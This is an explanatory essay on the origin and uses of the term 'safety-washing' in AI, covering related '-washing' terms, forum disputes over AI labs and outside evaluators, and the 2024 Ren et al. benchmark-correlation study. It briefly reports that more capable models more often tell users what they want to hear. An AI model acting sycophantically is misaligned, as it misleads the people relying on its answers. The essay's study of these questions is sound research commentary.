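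Another philosopher, Luciano Floridi, divided the charge into several kinds in 2019. "Ethics bluewashing" is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to appear more ethical than one is, which is close to what Vaintrob later called safety-washing. "Digital ethics shopping" is picking whichever principles justify what a company already does, which resembles the first tactic on Vaintrob's list, choosing the most convenient approach to safety. "Digital ethics lobbying" is exploiting ethics to delay or avoid good legislation. A critic could have used these terms to make most of the forum writers' complaints about companies, but Floridi had no obvious term for their worry that well-meaning researchers might deceive themselves.

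### Machinewashing

Obradovich and colleagues, researchers at the MIT Media Lab, warned against "machinewashing" in a 2019 Boston Globe article. They accused technology giants of trying to calm public fears with public relations campaigns that create "the surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality". These fears included job losses, racial bias in criminal sentencing, political polarisation and fatal crashes of self-driving cars. The term could therefore cover false reassurance about physical safety three years before Scholl's post, although the word refers to machines in general.

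Seele and Schultz credit Wagner with coining "machinewashing", but the title they cite contains "ethics-washing". They may have been crediting Wagner with the idea rather than the word, since they consider the two terms closely related and note that people use them interchangeably. Their table also includes a 2019 article on AI washing, which is a different accusation, so a count of early "washing" articles could easily combine unlike cases.

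Seele and Schultz define machinewashing as a strategy that organisations adopt to mislead people about ethical AI through words or actions. The misleading information can be in what a company says, what it leaves out, or the algorithm itself. They say companies may also use machinewashing for covert lobbying and to head off stricter regulation, which they think goes beyond greenwashing. The term applies mainly to technology companies but can include other organisations.

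They describe the practice as deliberate, so the charge includes intent. One of their examples shows what evidence of intent might look like, though outsiders rarely hear both the public and the private statements. At the World Economic Forum in 2019, the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose found business leaders publicly discussing "human-centered AI" while privately telling other managers, consultants and investors that they were racing to automate their own workforces.

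### Autonowashing

Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with machines, adapted the idea of greenwashing to cars in *Autonowashing* (2020). The word means overstating what a vehicle's automation can do. It is a criticism of carmakers for misleading drivers, who may then take their hands off the wheel or stop watching the road.

In an interview for TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in ‘self-driving’ cars* (2020), Dixon explained that engineers grade driving automation on a scale that was never designed for consumers. The scale runs from Level 0, which has no automation, to Level 5, at which a car can drive itself in all conditions. Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were Level 2 systems at the time, which assist drivers but need their full attention. Their names suggested something much more advanced.

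Autonowashing resembles AI washing in that the carmaker exaggerates how advanced its technology is, but it also implies a claim about safety, because a driver who believes that a car can drive itself will naturally also believe that it is safe to let it. A 2016 advertisement for the Mercedes-Benz E-Class made both claims, presenting the car as "an autonomous-thinking automobile that protects those inside and outside". Consumers complained that this was intentionally misleading, and the US Federal Trade Commission became involved. Mercedes fought the complaints but eventually withdrew the campaign. A critic today could reasonably call the advertisement safety-washing.

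It is less clear whether autonowashing has to be intentional. The summary of Dixon's paper says only that the capabilities of automation "are often overstated", which could happen through carelessness. TNW says that carmakers "manipulate" technical terms to oversell their cars, which implies intent.

Dixon's remedies also differ from those proposed on the forums. Dixon wanted carmakers to adopt common, clear names for their systems and to monitor drivers properly, because a driver's attention can be checked while the car is moving. Tesla's cars sensed whether someone was turning the steering wheel or resisting its turns, but drivers had found ways to fool the sensor. No comparable device could detect when a politician or an investor was placing too much trust in an AI company's safety team.

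### How easily people could coin the word twice

People can understand a new "-washing" word the first time they hear it if they know "greenwashing". *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends* (Gatti, Conti and Seele, 2025) has a chapter of nearly a hundred pages on the different kinds of washing and a short dictionary of them. One of its opening examples is "charitywashing", an accusation made over an Italian influencer's Christmas cake. The cake cost about three times as much as the unbranded version, and the marketing promised that the extra money would help fund a children's cancer ward, but the manufacturer had made a fixed donation that did not depend on sales.

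The best evidence that people can coin "safetywashing" independently comes from a study of the construction industry. *Safetywashing: The Strategic Use of Safety in the Construction Industry* (Ninan and Clegg, 2024) examines 106 Indian news articles from 2018 and 439 reader comments on them. It defines safetywashing as promoting safety practices "without full disclosure of negative information" to improve an organisation's image. Its reference list includes neither Scholl nor the "Safewash!" paper.

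Ninan and Clegg probably adapted their definition from an earlier definition of greenwashing. Their article quotes that definition as the selective disclosure of positive information "without full disclosure of negative information", and applies the same words to safety. Ninan had also been working on the idea before Scholl's post appeared, arguing in *Construction Safety in Media* (2021) that companies used safety strategically for branding and that managing safety was partly "impression management".

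Ninan and Clegg probably did not borrow the word from AI forums, because they use it quite differently. They treat safetywashing as a strategy that is not necessarily bad for safety, since even investments made for the sake of image can reduce accidents. They also apply the term to people who use safety to discredit a project, such as local opponents of a planned nuclear power plant at Jaitapur. Still, they submitted their article in August 2023, more than a year after Scholl's post, so they could have seen the word somewhere and forgotten it.

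New "-washing" words are so easy to form that it would be surprising if nobody had said "safety-washing" before July 2022. Scholl's post is the earliest dated text found so far that proposes the word for AI, but Scholl did not necessarily invent it. The word could easily have been coined more than once, so jacquesthibs could be right about its use in 2018 even if that was not where the forum got it. Scholl's post builds the term directly on "greenwashing" and never mentions ethics washing.

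## How forum writers have used the term since 2023

A list beneath Scholl's post shows 14 posts and comments that link to it, with their dates and scores. Three come from Vaintrob's essay, which she posted on both forums, and a comment on it. Another is a table of results from LessWrong's review of 2022. The other ten date from April 2023 to March 2026, with four in 2023 and two in each year since.

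The highest-scoring comment among them, with 99 points, appeared on 28 April 2023 in a debate about the word "notkilleveryoneism", a deliberately blunt name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. People who prefer it to "AI safety" want a name that companies can't easily attach to other work. Critch recommended "existential safety" for the same reason. On 14 July 2023, another commenter linked to Scholl's post in a discussion of xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk had just announced. xAI would have been a much bigger target than the little-known company in Scholl's example. But the commenter may have thought the post was relevant without meaning to accuse anyone.

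The list of ten links in three years misses most uses of the term. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled using it at least once every week or two for a year. That is at least 26 uses by one person, in roughly the same year that everybody else produced four links. Habryka was recommending Scholl's post at the time and may have overestimated, but even a quarter of that number would exceed the links. The list also leaves out speech, private messages and writers who credit someone other than Scholl. One Effective Altruism Forum commenter, for example, used the term to criticise the AI industry as a whole and cited Vaintrob. The same commenter called ethics washing a related technique, a connection that Scholl had not made.

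### The leading laboratories and "align-washing"

In January 2023, a reader of Vaintrob's essay accused leading laboratories, including Google and OpenAI, of "existential safety washing". Vaintrob had warned about companies that work on something easier and call it safety, but this reader objected to the reassurance that existential safety teams provide. Doing good research would not address that objection and might even strengthen it, because people find a respected team more reassuring.

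"Align-washing" is a similar accusation about jobs. Some time after the release of ChatGPT, a forum user wrote to the staff of 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good with their careers. Its job board listed openings at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, and described its listings as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. Some of these jobs had little obvious connection to safety, such as IT support at OpenAI and a product manager at Anthropic to develop prototypes for users.

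Under the heading "Align-washing", the writer raised a different problem that would remain even if every listing were a genuine safety job. The companies could use their alignment work "to market the impression that they are safety-conscious", and that impression could help them avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. Nine months later the writer published the letter and reported that 80,000 Hours had removed one of the jobs and changed little else. The charity said it removed the job because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had suggested.

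Anyone can check the complaint about IT support by reading the advertisement. The complaint about align-washing is harder to assess because it concerns what other people conclude from a safety team's existence. The commenter who cited Vaintrob said this gives people "an out", because they can tell themselves the laboratories are at least doing some safety work.

A reader of the published letter asked whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind worked on safety, or if the companies filled those jobs with less capable or less worried people. The letter's writer answered that engineers in other industries make a machine safe by first narrowing what it is for and who will use it. The writer said the AI companies' leaders wanted systems that everyone could use for everything, so safety researchers could not keep up and their role would be close to "ceremonial".

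The reader didn't think it was obvious that the research was ceremonial, and argued that even a ceremonial job could be worth taking:

- Safety researchers can see what is going on at a leading laboratory and use that knowledge later in their careers.
- Capabilities researchers may take safety more seriously if they eat lunch every day with somebody who is worried.
- Employees can blow the whistle on reckless behaviour, or at least leave a paper trail of concerns.
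- If a company's internal politics change, people who have thought about the problem will already be in place.

A safety team could provide these benefits even if its employer had bad motives and profited from the publicity. The letter's writer called whistleblowing "the crux", arguing that safety researchers at these companies might still do more good than harm if some employees were willing to expose bad engineering practices. But the writer, who asked "If not now, when?", had little confidence that employees would do so.

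The argument that a safety researcher lends the company credibility applies more to a famous researcher than to an ordinary applicant. A company with a hundred safety researchers looks no more careful when it hires one more. For most applicants, it probably matters more whether the team can change what the company does.

*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025) repeats the complaint about 80,000 Hours, with more attention to Anthropic's record. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and said they wanted to put safety first. According to the post, the company has since shifted from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards commercialising its models for Amazon and the military, yet 80,000 Hours has continued to recommend it to engineers. This is closer to an ordinary charge of washing because it compares what the company said with what it later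 did.

### Voluntary policies and the Paris summit

Some writers have used the term for policies rather than companies. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, announced a move from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy to a think tank, to work on how to detect dangerous AI capabilities early and what protections they would require. This continued earlier work on responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to having certain protections in place before its models reach certain capabilities, or to pausing until they are.

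A commenter asked which other ideas could appeal to a wider public and also "actually reduce risk and don't merely serve as applause lights or safety washing". An applause light is a phrase that wins approval without committing the speaker to anything. The commenter was treating safety-washing as a standard way for a policy to fail, not accusing anyone of it. The worry makes particular sense for voluntary policies, since a company gets good publicity for making a promise before it has to bear the costs of keeping it.

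Karnofsky suggested investigating real incidents in which AI systems behaved in worrying ways. He agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough and that regulation would be necessary, and said it should almost certainly be stricter than the rules companies set for themselves. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and acknowledged a significant conflict of interest that "isn't going away".

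*How the AI Safety Community Can Counter Safety Washing*, an unfinished post about the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, extends the accusation to governments. It argues that safety-washing happens because concern about AI safety has enough influence to make people say they support it, but not enough to make them do more. If so, safety-washing should be most common when the safety movement is moderately strong, because a weaker movement would not be worth deceiving and a stronger one could insist on real changes.

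The post's main evidence is the summit's official statement. France had dropped "safety" from the event's name and made it one of five themes, and the statement gave it one paragraph. That paragraph praised earlier summits' work on safety but promised only to address risks to "information integrity" and continue work on transparency. The post also objects to the phrase "Trust and Safety", arguing that "trust" comes first because companies want people to buy their products. This is weak evidence, since "trust and safety" has long been the technology industry's usual name for work on abuse and harmful content.

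The paragraph's praise for earlier safety work could count as safety-washing, but most of what happened in Paris could not, because people there were open about changing the subject and so gave no false impression of commitment. The lead organiser, Anne Bouverot, openly wanted to move away from catastrophic risks and called the earlier focus on them "a bit of a science fiction moment". The US vice president, JD Vance, began a speech by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety".

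One commenter agreed that safety-washing was "all over the place", but was surprised that a post about it didn't say more about Anthropic. The commenter said that few effective altruists had founded virology companies to handle dangerous pathogens more responsibly than their competitors, yet many accepted this kind of reasoning about AI. The commenter also thought that members of the movement had financial and personal ties to AI companies that led some to make excuses for those companies.

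### Anthropic's fellows and the question of blame

*Ethical Design Patterns*, a LessWrong essay of 30 September 2025, lists "safetywashing" among four recent ideas that help people think clearly about AI development, but does not accuse anyone of it. The essay compares these ideas to phrases that campaigners against drunk driving popularised in the United States, such as "designated driver", which made it easier to object to a friend's behaviour without starting a fight. It proposes that good ethical rules should let people discuss a subject in public without splitting into hostile camps.

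The word didn't meet that standard in a LessWrong argument about Anthropic's research programme for fellows, who are often new to the field. A critic had complained that about one in six of the programme's projects produced work that wasn't mainly about safety, and that another sixth served both safety and capabilities. A defender thought this was a good ratio, because research projects often end up somewhere other than where they started and the world was investing about thirty times as much in capabilities as in safety. The defender added that safetywashing was a bigger problem. The critic replied that presenting capabilities research as safety research was surely "a central example" of it, but later clarified that the researchers had probably not done so on purpose.

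The defender answered that safetywashing requires intent, so "accidental safetywashing" made about as much sense as "accidental first-degree murder". Another participant called this obviously wrong, because most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming either. Greenwashing scholars also disagree about whether intent is required, but the forum dispute was about particular people's reputations as well.

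A third writer knew many of the researchers and was confident that they sincerely cared about safety. This writer considered "safety washing" a personal attack and thought "bad safety research" would have been a fairer description of work that the critic thought harmful. The writer argued that mistakes were a simpler explanation than corrupt motives, and that if Anthropic's researchers were deliberately deceiving the public, some of them would probably resign and say so.

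The participant who had rejected the need for intent compared the researchers to scientists at a tobacco company. Outsiders would naturally be suspicious of "cigarette safety" research there, the participant argued, and should not need unusually strong evidence before raising the possibility of bias. Those scientists probably also found ways to see their work as honest. In the participant's view, the lack of public resignations meant little because Anthropic had asked people to sign agreements that forbade such criticism, although the company had said it did not plan to enforce them. The participant reported that people who had worked closely with Anthropic had made the accusation in private, but readers could not check this.

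The person who had objected to the personal attack was surprised that anybody used the word without implying intent, and asked for a definition. The reply roughly defined safety-washing as safety research at an AI company that is "substantially skewed by the economical and reputational incentives" of the company. Under this definition, the researchers may sincerely believe in their work, but their mistakes tend to suit their employer.

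This definition explains more precisely than Scholl's how sincere people could be involved, but it makes individual cases very hard to judge, because one convenient mistake could easily be an accident. A pattern of such mistakes across many papers would be better evidence, particularly if independent researchers erred equally often in both directions. Nobody in the argument made that comparison.

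One commenter jokingly proposed "safetywishing" as a gentler name for accidental safety-washing. Another doubted that a new name would help, because people were objecting to being blamed. This commenter argued that someone who gives a tobacco company a fig leaf is responsible for doing so, even if they have convinced themselves that their work is harmless. The first commenter replied that blame would only make people defensive, and that critics would do better to show researchers the harm.

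### Outside evaluators

By 2026, forum writers were making a similar charge against organisations that test the companies' models. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, posted on LessWrong on 12 March 2026, criticises Apollo Research, METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which look for dangerous capabilities in new AI systems and publish their findings. The post argues that these evaluators claim to be independent of the AI companies when they aren't, and so "de facto help with their PR". It links to Scholl's post but does not use the word "safetywashing".

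The best evidence for this concerns access. AI companies decide whether and when an evaluator can test a model, and which confidentiality terms it must accept. METR's chief executive had said in an interview that its work up to then did not provide "meaningful oversight", partly because METR had no formal permission to tell anyone if it found something concerning. The post's author also reports hearing from unnamed insiders that they would lose access if they publicly criticised the companies.

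The rest of the evidence is more mixed. Many senior evaluators used to work at AI companies, and the author thinks people will hesitate to criticise their friends and possible future employers. A commenter replied that expertise is scarce, that financial regulators also hire from the firms they regulate, and that it would be fairer to criticise particular decisions. The author also searched the evaluators' websites for "extinction" and found three results, two for METR and one for Apollo. The author argued that outsiders take this silence as a sign that the danger isn't urgent. But the post also quotes METR's mission statement, which is about assessing "catastrophic risks", so a search for one word understates how openly METR discusses the danger.

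It would be hard to accuse the evaluators of exaggerating what their tests prove, since the UK institute states that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". The accusation is stronger against their claims of independence, or against a company that cites a limited test as a general endorsement. The author also has an interest in the question, as an adviser to ControlAI, a campaign group that the post recommends to people who now fund or work on evaluations.

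One reader of *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argued that evaluators would be useful even if they do help with the companies' publicity. A law that constrains AI companies needs somebody to enforce it, the reader reasoned, and if competent evaluators already exist, legislators only have to make compulsory what companies now do voluntarily. The post argues against this kind of view on the grounds that evaluators draw money and attention away from the campaign for such a law, and that, as far as the author knew, no company had ever had to delay or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation.

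Other commenters thought the laws were already coming. One listed the EU's AI Act and recent state laws in California, New York and Texas, and believed evaluators had often helped get such rules passed. Another pointed out that the code of practice under the EU's Act calls for external evaluation of the most serious risks, though signing the code is voluntary. If evaluators did help bring about these rules, their work was useful for safety, even if companies also used it for publicity.

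## The 2024 study that measured safety benchmarks against capabilities

Forum writers who accused someone of safety-washing usually had to rely on judgement about people's motives, or about which research would turn out to be useful. In *Safetywashing*, posted in July 2024, Ren and colleagues tried to replace some of this judgement with measurement. They tested whether the AI models that do best on safety benchmarks are simply the most capable ones. For around half of the benchmarks they examined, ranking models by safety score gave a very similar order to ranking them by capability. A company could therefore raise its scores on many "safety" tests just by building a more capable model, and then advertise the higher scores as progress on safety.

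Nine of the twelve authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and the other three at universities.

### The connection to Scholl's post

Hendrycks is the clearest link between the study and the forum discussion. He contributed the idea for the study and made the main decisions about how to present it. Two years earlier, he had recommended X-Risk Sheets in a comment under Scholl's post. His comment doesn't contain the word "safetywashing", but he almost certainly saw it, since it was the post's title.

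Hendrycks also used the term between the post and the study, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues. The paper defines it as "overstating or misrepresenting one's commitment to safety" by exaggerating how well safety procedures, technical methods or evaluations work. In one example, an organisation publicises its dedication to safety but has very few researchers on projects that improve it. In another, developers improve a model's reasoning and advertise this as better adherence to human values, on the grounds that people might prefer correct reasoning. The first resembles Vaintrob's example of a safety team with little power, and the second became the subject of the 2024 study.

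Hendrycks and his colleagues gave no source for the word in 2023, and the reference list of the 2024 study includes neither Scholl nor Vaintrob. The team did cite informal writing, including an online essay by the alignment researcher Nate Soares and a Reddit community's answers to common questions. But it was quoting arguments from those pages, and researchers seldom cite anyone for a word, so the omission is poor evidence that Hendrycks learned the word somewhere else. Scholl's post is the most likely source given the order of events, though Hendrycks could also have heard the word in conversation.

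The study's argument predates the post. In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika compared how accurately image-recognition models classify photographs with how well they detect anomalies, meaning inputs unlike those they learned from. More accurate models generally detected anomalies better, but researchers could also improve detection without simply raising accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that "truthfulness" can similarly combine honesty with plain accuracy, which is a capability.

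Two years later, Ren and colleagues tested this kind of claim on dozens of models. They cited the 2022 paper and described it as "a philosophical discussion with narrow empirical analysis". They probably took the study's central idea from Hendrycks's earlier work and, at most, its name from Scholl.

### What the study counts as safety-washing

Ren and colleagues word their definition in two ways. In the abstract, safety-washing happens when "capability improvements are misrepresented as safety advancements". In the introduction, it concerns techniques that do not improve a system's safety disproportionately, compared with its other properties, but that people have "misconstrued" as safety research. (For the conference version, Ren and colleagues rewrote the abstract.)

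Misrepresenting something means giving a false account of it, and misconstruing it means misunderstanding it. The second wording could therefore apply even if researchers described their work accurately and their readers drew the wrong conclusion. The team later writes that the vagueness of "AI safety" lets people present capability gains as safety advances "intentionally or not". An accuser who follows this usage does not have to prove intent.

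Both wordings depend on differential safety progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what comes with a general rise in capabilities. Ren and colleagues explain it by comparing AI with ordinary computers. Engineers can usually tell whether a change makes a computer faster or more secure. If speed and security were as closely connected as capabilities and safety are in AI, someone could pass off work on speed as security research.

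The 2024 definition is narrower than most earlier ones, since it doesn't cover a company that sets up a powerless safety team or breaks a promise to fund one. But it is stricter in one respect. Scholl complained about projects that look more useful for alignment than they are. Under the 2024 definition, a technique can make models safer, just as its inventors say, and still count as safety-washing if it improves capabilities just as much and they call it safety research.

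### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

The study covers 26 chat models, which developers have trained to hold conversations and follow instructions, and 27 base models, which have not had this extra training. Ren and colleagues analysed the two groups separately. They also chose 12 capabilities benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medical examination questions and common-sense reasoning. The calculation then had four steps:

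1. They put the capabilities scores in a matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.
2. They standardised each column so that its average was 0 and its variance was 1. Otherwise, a benchmark with widely spread scores would have counted for more than one with closely bunched scores.
3. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. This combination is the first principal component, and each model's position along it is its capabilities score.
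4. For each safety benchmark, they compared the models' ranking on safety with their ranking by capabilities score. They reversed some safety scores first, so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

The third step amounts to a weighted sum. A model's capabilities score is *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>12</sub>*z*<sub>12</sub>, where *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>12</sub> are its standardised scores and *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>12</sub> are the weights. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so this single number captured 73.8% of the variation among chat models and 76.9% among base models. Chat models' scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model. The scores are meaningful only for comparing models within a group.

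The fourth step uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models have capability ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the most capable. On an invented safety test, the same models rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, where 5 is the safest. The two ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add to 4. For *n* models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squares. This gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, so the more capable models mostly look safer.

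On a second invented test, the models rank 4, 3, 5, 1 and 2. The squared rank differences add up to 32, and the correlation is 1 − 192/120, or −0.6, which means the more capable models mostly look less safe.

Ren and colleagues call this number the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage, so 0.8 becomes 80%. It measures how closely two rankings agree and does not mean that capabilities account for 80% of a safety score.

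The team gave two comparisons to show what counts as a high correlation. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 74.4% among the chat models. A "safety" benchmark with a similar correlation to a capabilities benchmark is about as close to it as capabilities benchmarks are to one another.

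Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low but set no threshold for high ones. They described 62.1% as high for one benchmark and 57.8% as moderate for another. The finding that about half of the benchmarks are highly correlated with capabilities therefore depends partly on the cutoff for a high correlation.

### Which safety tests follow capabilities

The results vary greatly, even between tests that are supposed to measure the same kind of safety. These are the main ones:

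| Benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% |
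| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 14.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It does not favour stereotypes | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | It does not guess from stereotypes | −37.3% | 30.8% |
| Sycophancy | It does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| WMDP (chemistry) | It lacks hazardous chemical knowledge | −81.1% | −90.8% |
| WMDP (cybersecurity) | It lacks hazardous hacking knowledge | −86.0% | −88.4% |
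| WMDP (biology) | It lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% | −92.5% |

MT-Bench tests alignment in the sense of giving people what they want, so its high correlation with capabilities fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier point that users prefer smarter models.

The ethics tests differed in how they related to capabilities. ETHICS mainly tests moral knowledge, meaning whether a model can recognise what is right. The sycophancy test measures how a model tends to behave, and more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of moral knowledge may generally correlate more closely with capabilities than tests of behaviour do, but warned against relying on this distinction without measuring each test.

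For most areas of safety research, the study sets out verbal arguments for and against working on them, to show that plausible reasoning can support either side. One argument about robustness to malicious inputs is that people who are harder to poison are not more intelligent, so a model's resistance to attack may have little to do with its capabilities. The opposing argument is that a truly intelligent system presumably wouldn't fall for simple tricks. The measurements supported neither argument in general. ANLI, an older set of misleading language questions, had a correlation of 81.5% with capabilities, while three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, had correlations between −28% and −43%.

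The hazardous-knowledge results are much less surprising. WMDP consists of questions about subjects that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and the team reversed the scores so that wrong answers count as safe. A model with broader knowledge will therefore score worse. Because a company can't improve its WMDP score by building a more capable model, the test gives little opportunity for the kind of safety-washing the study describes. But a company with a weak model could still advertise a good score that came from the model's general lack of knowledge.

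Ren and colleagues report that their conclusions generally do not change much for base models. This is true of the highest correlations, but the correlation for one jailbreak test fell from −31.4% in chat models to −79.2% in base models, and two of the three main bias tests changed sign. The bias correlations were weak in both groups, so they still support the claim that bias tests needn't correlate with capabilities, but whether they are positive or negative means little.

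The choice of benchmarks does not seem to have favored the team's own work. Hendrycks had helped create ETHICS, which had one of the highest correlations, and ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. Image models' scores on ImageNet-A had a 97.9% correlation with their ordinary accuracy. Members of the team had also worked on WMDP, which did well in the study.

### Two scores for the same forecasts

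A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them. Calibration is relevant to safety because an AI system that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong can warn its users. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of measuring calibration and got opposite results.

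One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. The other is root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better on both, so the team reversed the scores.

For chat models answering questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. These figures compare each measure with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capabilities score. Image models showed nearly the same contrast, with correlations of 98.5% and 15.2%.

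The reason is that the Brier score combines two quantities. If *c* is a model's confidence in its answer and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, the score is the average of (*p* − *c*)² plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The first part measures calibration, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part shrinks as a model becomes very accurate.

For example, suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for both. But the second part is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, for the second. A company could replace the first model with the second and announce a much better Brier score, even though calibration had not improved.

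The Brier score is the study's most convincing example, because its formula shows exactly how accuracy enters the safety score. Ren and colleagues accept that it can be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, whose accuracy may stay roughly the same. The problem arises when people use it to compare different models.

RMS calibration error is also partly related to accuracy. Its correlation rose to 47.9% when chat models answered PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. That is above the team's threshold for a low correlation, but far below the Brier score's 99.2% on the same questions.

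### Three causes and some remedies

Ren and colleagues name three processes that produce safety-washing. The first is "safety by association", where research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher often gets the safety label automatically, even if readers would have seen the same paper as ordinary capabilities research if someone else had written it. The second is public relations. Companies report safety scores that rise with capabilities to look responsible, particularly when the public or regulators pressure them. The third is grant applications, where researchers who want money from safety funders have a reason to describe capabilities work in terms of safety.

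These explanations are plausible, and the last two resemble the financial motives in accounts of greenwashing. Safety by association is more unusual because it can happen without anyone being misleading. A researcher could join a safety team, continue the same work and have others call it safety research. But the study contains no evidence of how common any of the three processes is. The team did not interview researchers, examine grant applications or count mislabeled papers.

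The recommendations follow more directly from the measurements:

- People who create a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation.
- They should try to design benchmarks that do not follow capabilities.
- Developers should not claim to have improved safety unless they have made differential progress, and should not use highly correlated benchmarks to support such claims.

A less drastic remedy would be to keep the existing benchmarks and agree on how to use them. For instance, researchers could test a safety technique by comparing one model's scores before and after applying it. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms would last once a benchmark became popular, because developers would want to report the higher scores that come with more capable models. They point to earlier research on how well image models cope with corrupted pictures, where the first measures took account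 of general accuracy but later researchers gradually moved away from them.

They also advised safety researchers to put less effort into problems that more capable models will probably solve. Developers can usually make a model more capable by using more calculation, or "compute", to train it. Among base models, the capabilities score had a 96.5% correlation with training compute. If a safety property improves along with capabilities, companies will probably improve it anyway as they spend more on training. Safety researchers could then concentrate on problems that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy and hazardous knowledge.

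This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it assumes the improvement will come soon enough. People will use today's models in the meantime. A property can also improve with every new model and still be inadequate for a dangerous use.

Soon after the study appeared, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* summarised it for readers without a technical background. It repeated the figure of about half and grouped the subjects by whether their correlation with capabilities was high, low or negative. Since the organisation was describing its own researchers' work, the newsletter helped to spread the finding but did not independently confirm it.

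### From correlation to accusation

A high capabilities correlation shows that someone could use a benchmark for safety-washing, but it doesn't show that anyone has. Supporting an accusation would also require a specific claim by a company or researcher and evidence that the claim gives a false impression. Almost all of the study's evidence concerns whether benchmarks could be used this way, and it mostly describes them, with appropriate caution, as "liable" or "prone" to be used for safetywashing.

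Ren and colleagues come closest to a specific accusation when they complain that Google DeepMind reported scores on one part of the BBQ benchmark as a safety measure for its Gemma models. BBQ has two kinds of question about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous kind, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks someone may be relying on a stereotype. In the other kind, the text contains the answer, and a model mostly needs to read carefully. The complaint is about this second kind, which the benchmark's creators had included only for comparison. Scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities.

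This is better evidence of safety-washing than a correlation alone, because it concerns something a company published. But Ren and colleagues call it a "mistake", and they do not show how much of Gemma's score was due to its general capabilities. They could have checked whether Gemma did better than other models with similar capabilities scores.

The invented example with a correlation of 0.8 shows why this check matters. The least capable of the five models ranked fourth on safety, ahead of a more capable model. Its developers may have done something useful for safety, even though the benchmark closely follows capabilities overall. A high correlation is a reason to examine a safety claim more carefully before accusing anyone of safety-washing.

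A correlation also doesn't show that capabilities caused the higher safety scores. Well-funded developers may train more capable models and also spend more on making them safe. The base models help rule this out as a full explanation, because they haven't had the later training in which developers do much of their safety work. TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capabilities among base models, so general capabilities probably account for much of the result.

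#### Safety that comes with capabilities

A property can improve along with capabilities and still matter for safety. A medical chatbot that makes fewer factual errors is less likely to harm patients, whether its developers used a safety technique or trained a bigger model. An advertisement that calls it more accurate and therefore safer for medical use may be true, but under the study's third recommendation the developers should not claim any improvement in safety.

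Ren and colleagues answer that a more capable model can be safer in one way and more dangerous in another. The same increase in knowledge that reduces factual errors may also help someone make a weapon. This is a good reason to object if a company uses a TruthfulQA score to call its model safer overall, but a weaker one if the company claims only that the model makes fewer factual errors. Whether an accusation of safety-washing is fair probably depends more on which claim the company made than on the benchmark's exact correlation with capabilities.

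A high correlation may also mean that the test measures the intended property poorly. Ren and colleagues raise this possibility about alignment. Many researchers worry about rare cases in which a very capable system misunderstands or ignores what people want. If such cases would persist in more capable models, MT-Bench fails to capture them, and its high correlation is little evidence of whether alignment in that sense is improving.

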